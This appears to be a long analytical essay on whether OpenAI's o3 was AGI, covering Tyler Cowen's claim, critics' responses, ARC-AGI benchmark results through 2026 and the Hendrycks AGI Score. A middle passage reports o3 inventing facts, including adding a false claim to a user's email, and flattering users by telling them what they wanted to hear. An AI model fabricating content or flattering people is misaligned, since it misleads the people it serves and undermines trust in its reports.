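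Marcus has a testable explanation for them. He thinks language models do well when a prompt is close to their training data and often fail when it differs in some subtle way. The surgeon riddle fits this explanation well. A chess problem devised by the journalist Kelsey Piper fits it less well. She shows a model a position and asks for a move that gives immediate checkmate, though none exists, to see whether the model says so. Nearly every such puzzle in the training data has a solution, so a model is likely to invent one. According to Piper, the first to pass was o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o3, after reasoning for almost eight minutes. These models did have the tendency Marcus describes, but enough reasoning could sometimes overcome it.

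Marcus also asked why o3 should have crossed the line when earlier models had not. Cowen does not say in his posts, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that AGI is a useful concept, offer an explanation in Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They trace the excitement to OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning to teach o3 to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. o3 can search much as a person comparing products does, reading a few reviews, learning which features matter and then searching again. This makes it much more useful, though not necessarily much more intelligent. One user quoted by Mowshowitz thought it felt like o1 with several relevant search results added to every prompt. Cowen may therefore have judged o3 to be AGI partly because it was more convenient to use.

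Benzon's objection about the physical world concerns abilities that Cowen's questions did not test. He predicted that no machine would think profound thoughts until it was comfortable with physical things, and pointed out that deep scientific thinkers often rely on physical intuition. He admitted he could not quite explain why he believed this. Another commenter gave what is probably the best answer, that controlling a body is a separate problem from doing office work on a computer. Cowen's later definition covers only intellectual tasks, so it leaves out robots.

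Benzon had also expected that researchers would understand how language models work before anyone built AGI, and in April 2025 they plainly did not. That would make the arrival of AGI surprising, but it is not a reason to doubt that o3 was AGI, because people recognised intelligence in one another long before they knew anything about neurons.

Cowen's questions also left out many abilities that do not need a body. A commenter on Milan's Effective Altruism Forum post proposed harder tests. One was a Turing test with no time limit and judges who know the weaknesses of language models. Another was to replace a journalist or paralegal with a model that got no more supervision than a person in the job would. Answers to Cowen's questions about novels and tariffs provide almost no evidence of whether a model could pass either test.

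Cowen and Dwarkesh Patel, both experienced users, may disagree because they use AI for different tasks. Patel, who also hosts an interview podcast, wrote in Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for post-production, and that it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that he contrasted his view directly with Cowen's and sees the inability to learn on the job as the main obstacle. Cowen says that AI has halved the time he needs to prepare for an episode. o3 is well suited to that work, which involves asking new questions about each guest, but it can't do the same job every week and improve with feedback, as post-production requires.

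Finally, Marcus questioned whether Cowen was qualified to judge, and described AI as a field that Cowen "doesn't fully understand". This is Marcus's weakest point. An art dealer is better placed than a computer scientist to judge an answer about the art market, and Cowen is certainly competent to mark answers on trade policy. But Cowen claimed that o3 was superior on a vast array of topics, and nobody is qualified to mark answers on all of them.

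Specialists who tested o3 in their own fields gave more mixed reports, many of which Mowshowitz collected. The mathematician Daniel Litt found it excellent when it had the right tool but disappointing when it had to reason without one. A user who works with dense legal documents thought its analysis was less insightful than that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or Google's Gemini. Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher, found its research ideas better than any other model's but still saw "a significant gap between o3 and me".

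### What a skilled user's impression can show

One good answer proves that a model can produce such an answer, whatever its average score, so an inquisitive user can discover abilities that nobody has built a test for. Mollick's cheese shop is a good example, since no standard benchmark in April 2025 required a business plan, a logo and a website in one go. Impressions are also decent evidence of usefulness. Cowen said in July that he used o3 and o3-pro every day and preferred them to a specialist human guide for research and travel planning. His habits are some evidence because he had plenty of alternatives. His surprise is also evidence, because he had followed the field closely and o3 still exceeded his expectations.

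Users' impressions are a poor measure of how often a model fails, because users don't notice every error. If a model gets 20% of a user's questions wrong and the user catches a quarter of the mistakes, it will appear to be wrong only 5% of the time. The user then has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of noticing no errors in 20 independent questions. Users outside their own field will notice fewer errors, and Mollick himself warned that o3's ability to do so much from a single prompt makes its work harder to check, "especially for non-experts".

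In *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025), Mowshowitz passed on many complaints that o3 made things up, including one from Peter Wildeford, who had caught it inventing facts three times in about ten hours of use. In one case it had added a false claim about Wildeford's actions to an email he was about to send. Mowshowitz wrote that o3 did not seem to lie to him, and that he considered himself very good at spotting such things. Immediately after he published the post, o3 made up an answer to his question about summer camps. He added a note wondering whether he had been asking the right questions, or the wrong ones.

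A model can also impress the person judging it through flattery, without giving better answers. Mowshowitz noticed that o3 often disagreed with users on substance but still told them what they seemed to want to hear. He saw this in the examples that accompanied one of the most enthusiastic reviews, whose author did not seem to have noticed.

Different people's impressions of a model are also hard to compare. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that some users considered o3 a big enough advance to be called AGI, while others saw marginal improvements at best. This disagreement suggests that people don't reliably know AGI when they see it. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that each person has a different kind of work in mind, and that the gap between general ability and practical usefulness varies enormously from one kind to another.

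Cowen could have made his evidence much stronger with little extra work. He could have fixed a list of questions in advance, collected answers from o3 and from experts, removed the names, and asked other specialists to choose the better answers. This would still have tested only question answering, but it would have produced a success rate that others could check.

### Later endorsements

Cowen has not withdrawn the claim, and he repeated it in July. A day after first making it, he wrote "I don't mind if you don't want to call it AGI", but he was indifferent only to the word. Chelsea Sierra Voss of OpenAI endorsed his view soon after o3's release with the words "Tyler's right". She compared o1 to a peer and o3 to an intimidatingly smart friend with a doctorate in whatever she asked about.

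Others have since made similar claims about newer models. In January 2026, the novelist Robin Sloan wrote in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that "generality has been achieved" and that nobody would ever know exactly when.

Mollick appears to have moved closer to Cowen. Blockchain.News' *AGI Debate Rekindled* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 he suggested agreeing, in retrospect, that o3 had been AGI. The report is a poor source, since it confuses o3 with GPT-3, a model from 2020, but the reasons it gives fit what Mollick had written before. Agreeing would end an unproductive argument and teach people that AGI does not transform society by itself. Neither reason depends on new evidence about o3. Cowen, who supported the label, had argued from the start that AGI would change little at first. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of it, hold that a declaration of AGI has no practical consequences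 for businesses or governments. By this point Cowen, Narayanan, Kapoor and Mollick, a former agnostic, agreed that the label predicts little.

Marcus still rejects Cowen's claim. In May 2026, he marked its anniversary with a sarcastic post on X congratulating AGI on an "amazing, hallucination-free year" (Marcus, 2026).

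## o3 and GPT-5 on two generations of ARC-AGI puzzles

Cowen judged o3 by what it could tell him about paintings and tariffs. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that this kind of knowledge would be no help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at many tasks by supplying enough data and practice. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" and named three things that a fair measure has to take into account:

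- Priors: what the system knows or can do before it starts learning.
- Experience: the data and practice it has had since then.
- Generalization difficulty: how far the test tasks differ from anything it has practised.

If two people with the same background play a new card game equally well, one after five rounds and the other after five hundred, they have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, at least at card games. Cowen's evidence is weak on this view, since o3 had been trained on a vast amount of text before he asked it anything. Cowen could reply that he cares about what o3 can do now, however it learned to do it.

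Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant experience o3 has had, so Chollet can't adjust its score for that experience. He tried to design the ARC puzzles so that experience wouldn't help. Each puzzle follows its own rule, and solving it takes only what psychologists call core knowledge, the ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry that children typically have before they are four.

### How a puzzle works

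Most puzzles in the first version each have a single rule. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives "objects fall down" as an example, and the small invented puzzle below uses that rule. People see coloured squares, but a language model receives numbers. Here 3 is green, 6 is magenta and 0 is an empty cell.

```
First example        Second example       Test
3 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 6     0 0 0      3 6 0     ? ? ?
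0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 3 0  →  0 0 6      0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     3 0 0      0 0 6     0 3 6      3 0 6     ? ? ?
```

The first example fits at least three rules: coloured cells fall to the bottom, they move down two rows, or the whole grid turns upside down. Of these, only falling fits the second example, because turning that grid upside down would change nothing and its green cell moves down one row rather than two. The magenta cells also show that a falling cell stops when it lands on another. In the test grid, the upper green cell therefore lands on the lower one, and the left-hand magenta cell falls to the bottom. The top row of the answer is empty, the middle row is 3 0 0 and the bottom row is 3 6 6.

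Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, usually with about three examples. The test-taker must produce the whole output grid and gets two attempts. ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public puzzles, half of them for training, and two hidden sets of 100. ARC Prize calls one hidden set "semi-private" because it has never published those puzzles but has to send them to companies' servers to test their models.

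Ordinary language models did very badly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, even though developers had scaled up such models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime.

### The December 2024 test of o3-preview

ARC Prize ran o3-preview on the 100 semi-private puzzles at two levels of compute, which OpenAI chose.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
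| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | about $27 | $4,560 |

The figures for tokens per sample are the total tokens divided by the number of puzzles and samples. They are almost the same for both runs, so in the more expensive run o3-preview made about 170 times as many attempts of about the same length, rather than reasoning for longer in each one. Outsiders can only guess how the system chose among the attempts.

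The additional attempts cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 24% to 12.5%. By ARC Prize's current estimate, the expensive run cost about $453,000 more than the cheap one and solved about 12 more puzzles, which is about $38,000 per additional puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

These costs are estimates because OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to assume a price per token. In March 2025 it used the price of o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, so Chollet and colleagues put the cost at $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which produced the lower figures in the table for the same number of tokens. The choice of price affects one official result, because ARC Prize had accepted the 75.7% score for a leaderboard with a $10,000 limit, and at $200 per puzzle the run would have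 cost $20,000.

OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. This was within the rules, since the set exists to teach test-takers the format and the core knowledge they need. But people solve the puzzles without such practice, and by Chollet's definition, a score reached with more practice is evidence of less intelligence. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training when it published the results, so it could not estimate how many points the training added.

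The puzzles were also vulnerable to brute force. In the first public contest, in 2020, most of the successful entries tried enormous numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. The best entry solved only 20% of the private set, but 49% of those puzzles were solved by at least one team. By December 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute contest programs could score 81%, which is between o3-preview's two results.

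*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore asks whether the 87.5% showed that o3 was intelligent or that ARC-AGI was a limited measure of intelligence. It probably showed some of both. People had built the contest programs only for these puzzles, whereas o3-preview was a general language model with some training on them. The same score is more impressive from o3-preview, but about half the test didn't require the kind of reasoning that Chollet wanted to measure.

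### Chollet's verdict

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small procedures learned from human text. Given a prompt, the model retrieves a matching procedure and applies it, which works well until a task needs one it hasn't stored. He argued that using more compute with GPT-4 could never have produced o3's scores. o3 could combine old procedures into a new one while answering, and its chain of thought was that new procedure.

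He also saw two limits. The procedures are written in ordinary language rather than code, so a computer can't run them to check whether they work. He thought o3 also depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. That looks less convincing now, because a few weeks later DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from automatically checked answers.

Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. He had always described ARC-AGI as a research tool, and passing it was never supposed to prove general intelligence. o3-preview still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9% of the public evaluation set even with 1,024 samples per puzzle. Early tests also suggested that ARC-AGI-2, then in preparation, might reduce its score to under 30%, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%.

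He then said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

This criterion has an advantage over any fixed test, because a developer can't train a model for tasks nobody has thought of yet. It also explains why no score on ARC-AGI-1 could have changed Chollet's mind while he had harder puzzles ready. o3's score of 87.5% didn't mean that it was seven-eighths of the way to AGI.

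But the criterion can only establish that a model isn't AGI. One family of tasks that people find easy and the model fails is enough, while a failure to find any might just mean that the designers ran out of ideas. The criterion also leaves out tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, which are most of what impressed Cowen. A model could surpass every human scientist and still not count as AGI by Chollet's definition because it failed a coloured-grid game that people find easy.

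### The o3 that OpenAI released

When ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored 41% on the semi-private set at low effort and 53% at medium. The medium score is slightly harsh because o3 returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked those wrong. o3 got 57% of the other 93 right.

Even so, o3 scored much lower than the 75.7% that o3-preview had achieved with six samples. The chat tuning and the smaller amount of compute may both have hurt its performance. OpenAI had also not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, although its training data probably included some from the web. ARC Prize's results can't separate these causes, but they do show that the model Cowen called AGI was worse at the puzzles than o3-preview.

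At high effort, o3 often timed out or returned nothing. It answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on the full set could therefore be anywhere from 30%, well below its medium-effort score, to 93%, depending on how many of the missing answers would have been right. ARC Prize left these runs off its leaderboard because that range was too wide to be useful and the 82% was almost certainly too high, since o3 had mostly answered the easy puzzles. Earlier answers were more accurate than later ones, wrong answers tended to use more tokens, and lower effort settings also tended to fail the puzzles that o3 left unanswered at high effort. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 answered 15 of 120 puzzles at high effort and got about one right.

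### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same coloured grids and the same two attempts, but the grids are generally larger and contain more objects, and the designers tried to avoid puzzles that brute force could solve. Chollet and colleagues describe four ways in which they made the rules harder:

- Several rules at once. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each one into the hole that matches it.
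- Several steps in order. Where one object goes depends on where the previous one went, so nobody can work out the end result without going through the steps.
- Rules that depend on context. Something elsewhere in the grid changes how the main rule applies.
- Symbols with a local meaning. The puzzle itself defines what a shape or colour stands for.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two reasoning steps. People also solve them faster than ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although Chollet and colleagues had earlier given 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

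ARC-AGI-1 had no proper human baseline. Two people had tried its private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize paid 407 people from a wide range of occupations to solve candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions in a conference room, with a $5 bonus for each correct one. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, and 62% succeeded. Programmers and people good at mathematics did not do clearly better than anyone else, which suggests that specialist training doesn't help with the puzzles.

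ARC Prize then kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, out of between two and ten who tried each one. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 comes from this rule, so it describes what a small group can do between them. If ten people each have a 62% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will succeed 99.9% of the time. A typical participant working alone solved about 60%, or 66% if we count only the puzzles ARC Prize kept.

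The distinction hardly matters for o3, because 3% is far below both figures, but it matters more for later systems. In December 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that a system built around GPT-5.2 had reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which it described as well above human level. The score was above the average participant's but below the group's.

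### How far the scores fell

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-pro, low effort | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 65.7% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 70.2% | 18.3% |
| ARChitects, winner of the 2024 contest | 56% | 2.5% |
| Icecuber, winner of the 2020 contest | 17% | 1.6% |

Of the 120 puzzles in the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, o3 solved two or three at low effort and three or four at medium. GPT-5 solved about 12 and GPT-5 Pro 22. Chollet and colleagues do not generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a system can reach them through lucky pattern matches. We therefore can't distinguish o3 from Icecuber, a brute-force program from 2020, on ARC-AGI-2, although o3 scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5 was the first of OpenAI's three generations to score clearly above zero on ARC-AGI-2.

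### Why they fell

There are four plausible explanations, and they don't exclude one another.

Harder combinations of rules probably account for most of the fall. If solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were like solving five ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a row, a model that solves a proportion *p* of the older puzzles would solve *p*^5 of the newer ones. That gives 4% for o3 at medium effort, 12% for GPT-5 and 17% for GPT-5 Pro. Their actual scores were 2.9%, 9.9% and 18.3%. Five was chosen to fit these scores, and real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but the same number comes close for all three models.

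If this is roughly right, o3 could have failed without lacking some special ability, because errors add up over several steps, much as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. The survey instead concludes that all types of system share a fundamental weakness in combining rules, because scores fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 for each type. But the fall was not uniform across OpenAI's models. From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, the score fell by a factor of 18 for o3 at medium effort, under 7 for GPT-5 and under 4 for GPT-5 Pro. The gap shrank quickly as the models became more reliable, which is what accumulating errors would produce.

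Limited compute explains o3's ARC-AGI-2 score less well than GPT-5's. Raising o3 from low to medium effort doubled the cost per puzzle, from $1.22 to $2.52, but solved only about one more puzzle. GPT-5 Pro, which uses parallel compute, scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.

Compute should help a stronger model more. A correct rule has to reproduce all the examples in a puzzle, so a system can propose a rule, test it on the examples, correct it and try again. This works only if the model sometimes comes up with a rule that is nearly right. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a loop of this kind, built by the company Poetiq, raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

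Contest entries show that money was not o3's main problem. The winner of the 2025 contest, a team from Nvidia, scored 24% on private puzzles of similar difficulty at $0.20 per puzzle, less than a tenth of what o3 cost at medium effort. The team had trained a small model on large numbers of artificial puzzles and trained it further on each new puzzle during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran an open-source model for twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors, with no internet connection.

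o3's score may also have fallen on ARC-AGI-2 partly because o3 had been exposed to the older puzzles. The ARC-AGI-1 public puzzles had been online since 2019, and if o3 had learned from them or from discussions of them, its 53% would overstate how well it handled new problems. This is plausible, but the score of Icecuber, a search program that never learned anything from the web, also fell, from 17% to 1.6%. The new puzzles must therefore be harder even for a system with no such exposure.

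Finally, the designers were looking for puzzles that AI would fail. Their stated guideline was "Easy for humans, hard for AI", and Chollet was predicting a poor score for o3 three months before the puzzles came out. This was fair, since Chollet's criterion is only whether such tasks exist, but it means that o3's 2.9% isn't an estimate of how often it would fail at new problems in general. Similarly, if an examiner built a spelling test from the kinds of words a pupil gets wrong, a score of 3% wouldn't mean that the pupil misspells 97% of English words.

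The score also can't be used to rank different kinds of system by general intelligence. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that only solves such puzzles and can't read a sentence, scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, well above o3 and close to GPT-5.

The Effective Altruism Forum post that treated o3's 3% as clear evidence of a large gap was therefore right by Chollet's standard. In April 2025, there were many puzzles that ordinary people solved in a few minutes and o3 almost never solved. The score was much weaker evidence of how large the gap was or how long it would last.

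### The puzzles in 2026

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where o3 had scored 2.9% fifteen months earlier. The rough five-puzzle calculation would have predicted 88% on ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026 that Yi-Chia Chen had won that year's contest with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than three times GPT-5's score.

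So the low scores of 2025 did not show that reasoning models could not solve this kind of problem. Opus 5, like o3, writes a chain of thought before it answers.

Chollet and colleagues think developers have to some extent trained their models on the puzzles, though they can't tell whether anyone intended it, so the new scores may partly reflect practice rather than intelligence. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches the ARC colour code. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until hardly any puzzle in the hidden sets was new to it. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much any of this raised the scores.

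The obvious check is to test the models in a format they have not practised. ARC Prize released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones build on what the player learned earlier. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, so a model that wins after many wasted actions gets little credit.

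At first, the pattern of 2025 repeated. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models, on games that people had solved without special training. The models often identified what a single action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves as a result. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level because a wrong theory happened to work, then failed the second because it kept using that theory.

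The scores then rose much faster than they had on ARC-AGI-2.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

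The last column matters because a game takes many moves. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The alternative set-up preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, so the model can build on work it has already done. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that these two changes alone tripled GPT-5.6's score.

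Other software around the model can make an even bigger difference. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this software and 95.35% with it. The model was the same, so most of its earlier failure came from how people had been running it.

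This also casts some doubt on the 2025 scores, though less than it might seem, because each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is a single question and o3 and GPT-5 had no earlier moves to forget. They might still have done better with software that let them write a rule as code and run it on the examples. Poetiq's results with Gemini suggest that GPT-5, which already solved some of the puzzles, would have gained more from such software than o3 would have.

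The fast rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is also evidence that the later ARC-AGI-2 scores did not come only from practice with coloured grids. The ARC-AGI-3 games require exploration and planning, which the older puzzles never tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels and invented its own shorthand to track each game's rules. The table's scores come from games that ARC Prize had not published, though developers may have practised on the public ones.

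Chollet and his colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AGI had not arrived by his criterion, and the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 proved them right within weeks. Nine months later, the leading models had nearly solved those games as well. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones, which most people don't find easy. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks either, a low score would no longer count against AGI as Chollet defined it in 2024.

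## GPT-5's score of 57% on ten human abilities

Chollet's criterion can show that a model isn't AGI, but not how far it has to go. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure that distance. They define AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the range of a system's mental abilities, and proficiency is how good it is at each.

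"A Definition of AGI" divides human cognition into ten domains worth ten points each and scores GPT-4 and GPT-5 on all of them. It calls the total the AGI Score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, got 27%, and GPT-5 got 57%. The first version of the paper, in October 2025, gave GPT-5 58%, and some later work still uses that figure.

### Where the ten domains come from

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that scores on some tests are especially closely correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, probably knows a lot of facts too, but may not have especially fast reactions. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to explain many correlated scores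 by a smaller number of underlying abilities.

CHC arranges these abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as reading speed or judging rhythm. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and the top layer is general intelligence, which psychologists call *g*. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, notes that nearly all the major IQ tests have adopted this approach over the past three decades.

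Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten domains on the middle layer. They merged several kinds of speed into one domain and left out bodily skills, so a model doesn't need a robot body to score 100%. They also didn't use the top layer. In people, a good score on a reasoning test predicts good scores on most other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't assume this is true of AI, so they gave reasoning the same ten points as hearing or speed.

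### What GPT-5 could and could not do

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
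| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number from two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a noisy recording | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal at once | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain consists of smaller tests, most worth between one and four points. Some have an exact pass mark. In arithmetic, for instance, a model earns both points by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Others have only a description and a few examples, so the tester has to judge whether the model can do the task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different testers might arrive at different totals, so a one-point difference, like that between 58% and 57%, means very little.

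The 57% score came from GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, where a router picks the model for each answer. The reasoning model alone might have done better on the reasoning tests and worse on the speed tests.

GPT-5's only zero was for storing new long-term memories. The tester gives the model something to remember, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story or an invented cipher, then asks about it in a new session after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. GPT-5's parameters don't change after training, so it can't carry anything from one session to the next without other software, and the rules forbid external tools. More attempts therefore would not have helped. *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) reported that Altman had named the same gap at the launch.

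Long-term memory retrieval is a model's ability to recall what it learned in training. GPT-5 got four of the six points for fluency, which means producing many ideas or words quickly. GPT-4 got the same four points without being able to see or draw, so the two missing points are probably for naming objects in a slideshow and for sketching designs. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. A model earns those points if, without searching the web, it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

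Working memory holds information for a few moments while a person or model uses it. GPT-5 got full marks for text. It got zero of the two points for remembering and altering sounds, one of the four for images and video, and one of the two for tasks that mix several kinds of input. In one video test, a model must answer questions about a film up to three hours long.

In vision, GPT-5 got two of the four points for recognising what is in a picture or video and two of the three for generating pictures and video. It got no points for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes and reading charts, or for scanning a picture, as people do when they solve a maze or count the fingers on a hand.

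GPT-5's results in hearing were similarly uneven. It got all four points for transcribing speech and two of the three for speaking naturally, but failed the three one-point tests of rhythm, musical judgement and speech sounds. Tasks in these tests include deciding which of two piano notes is higher and saying the word "glint" without the "l".

The speed domain has ten one-point tests. GPT-5 read, wrote and calculated at least as fast as a well-educated adult but failed the other seven, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the model is slow with pictures and sound and often takes a long time to answer when it reasons. Test-time compute raised scores on the AIME and the ARC puzzles, but it can lower them on the speed tests because delays count against the model.

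GPT-5 lost three points in on-the-spot reasoning. It lost two for induction, which is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. It lost the third for adaptation, which is tested with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning.

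The pass marks are much stricter in some parts of the test than in others. A model gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in American advanced high-school exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology, and full marks for social science if it does so in two of five subjects. But to get any marks for visual reasoning, it has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests reading clock faces. The hallucination test also appears to be all or nothing, so a model that invented 6% of its answers would get the same zero as one that invented half. These rules make GPT-5's abilities look somewhat more uneven than they are, though they don't explain its zero for memory storage.

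Most well-educated adults would not score 100% either. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a perfect score represents mastery of everything they test, rather than a college graduate's level. Full marks for induction require a result in the top tenth of the population, and one of the vision points is for generating short videos, which nobody can do without equipment. So 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 had 57% of an ordinary graduate's abilities.

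### How the total depends on the rule for combining scores

GPT-5's ten scores average 57%. The first four, which cover knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, average 90%, and the lowest of the ten is 0%. Someone who only types questions to GPT-5 relies mostly on the first four domains and might reasonably find 57% too low, while someone who wants an assistant to remember last month's work might find it too high.

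In an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, a high score makes up for a low one point for point. Low scores pull a geometric mean down more. To calculate it for ten scores, we multiply them together and take the tenth root. For two scores of 90% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 50%, but the geometric mean is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, which is 30%.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 0% regardless of its other nine scores, because the scores are multiplied together and one of them is zero. A common workaround is to replace the zero with a tiny positive number, called a floor. With scores written as fractions of full marks, a floor of 0.000001 gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%, and a floor of 0.001 gives about 31%. The larger floor roughly doubles the result, although both represent remembering practically nothing.

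### Fourati's alternative score of 24%

Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, argues that the arithmetic mean hides failures that would cripple a general intelligence. He points out that human abilities depend on one another; reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory. He therefore wants a measure that rewards "coherent sufficiency", or adequate ability in every domain.

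His measure, from October 2025, averages over a whole family of means instead of choosing one:

```
M(p)  = [ (s1^p + s2^p + ... + s10^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Score = 1/2 × the integral of M(p) from p = -1 to p = 1
```

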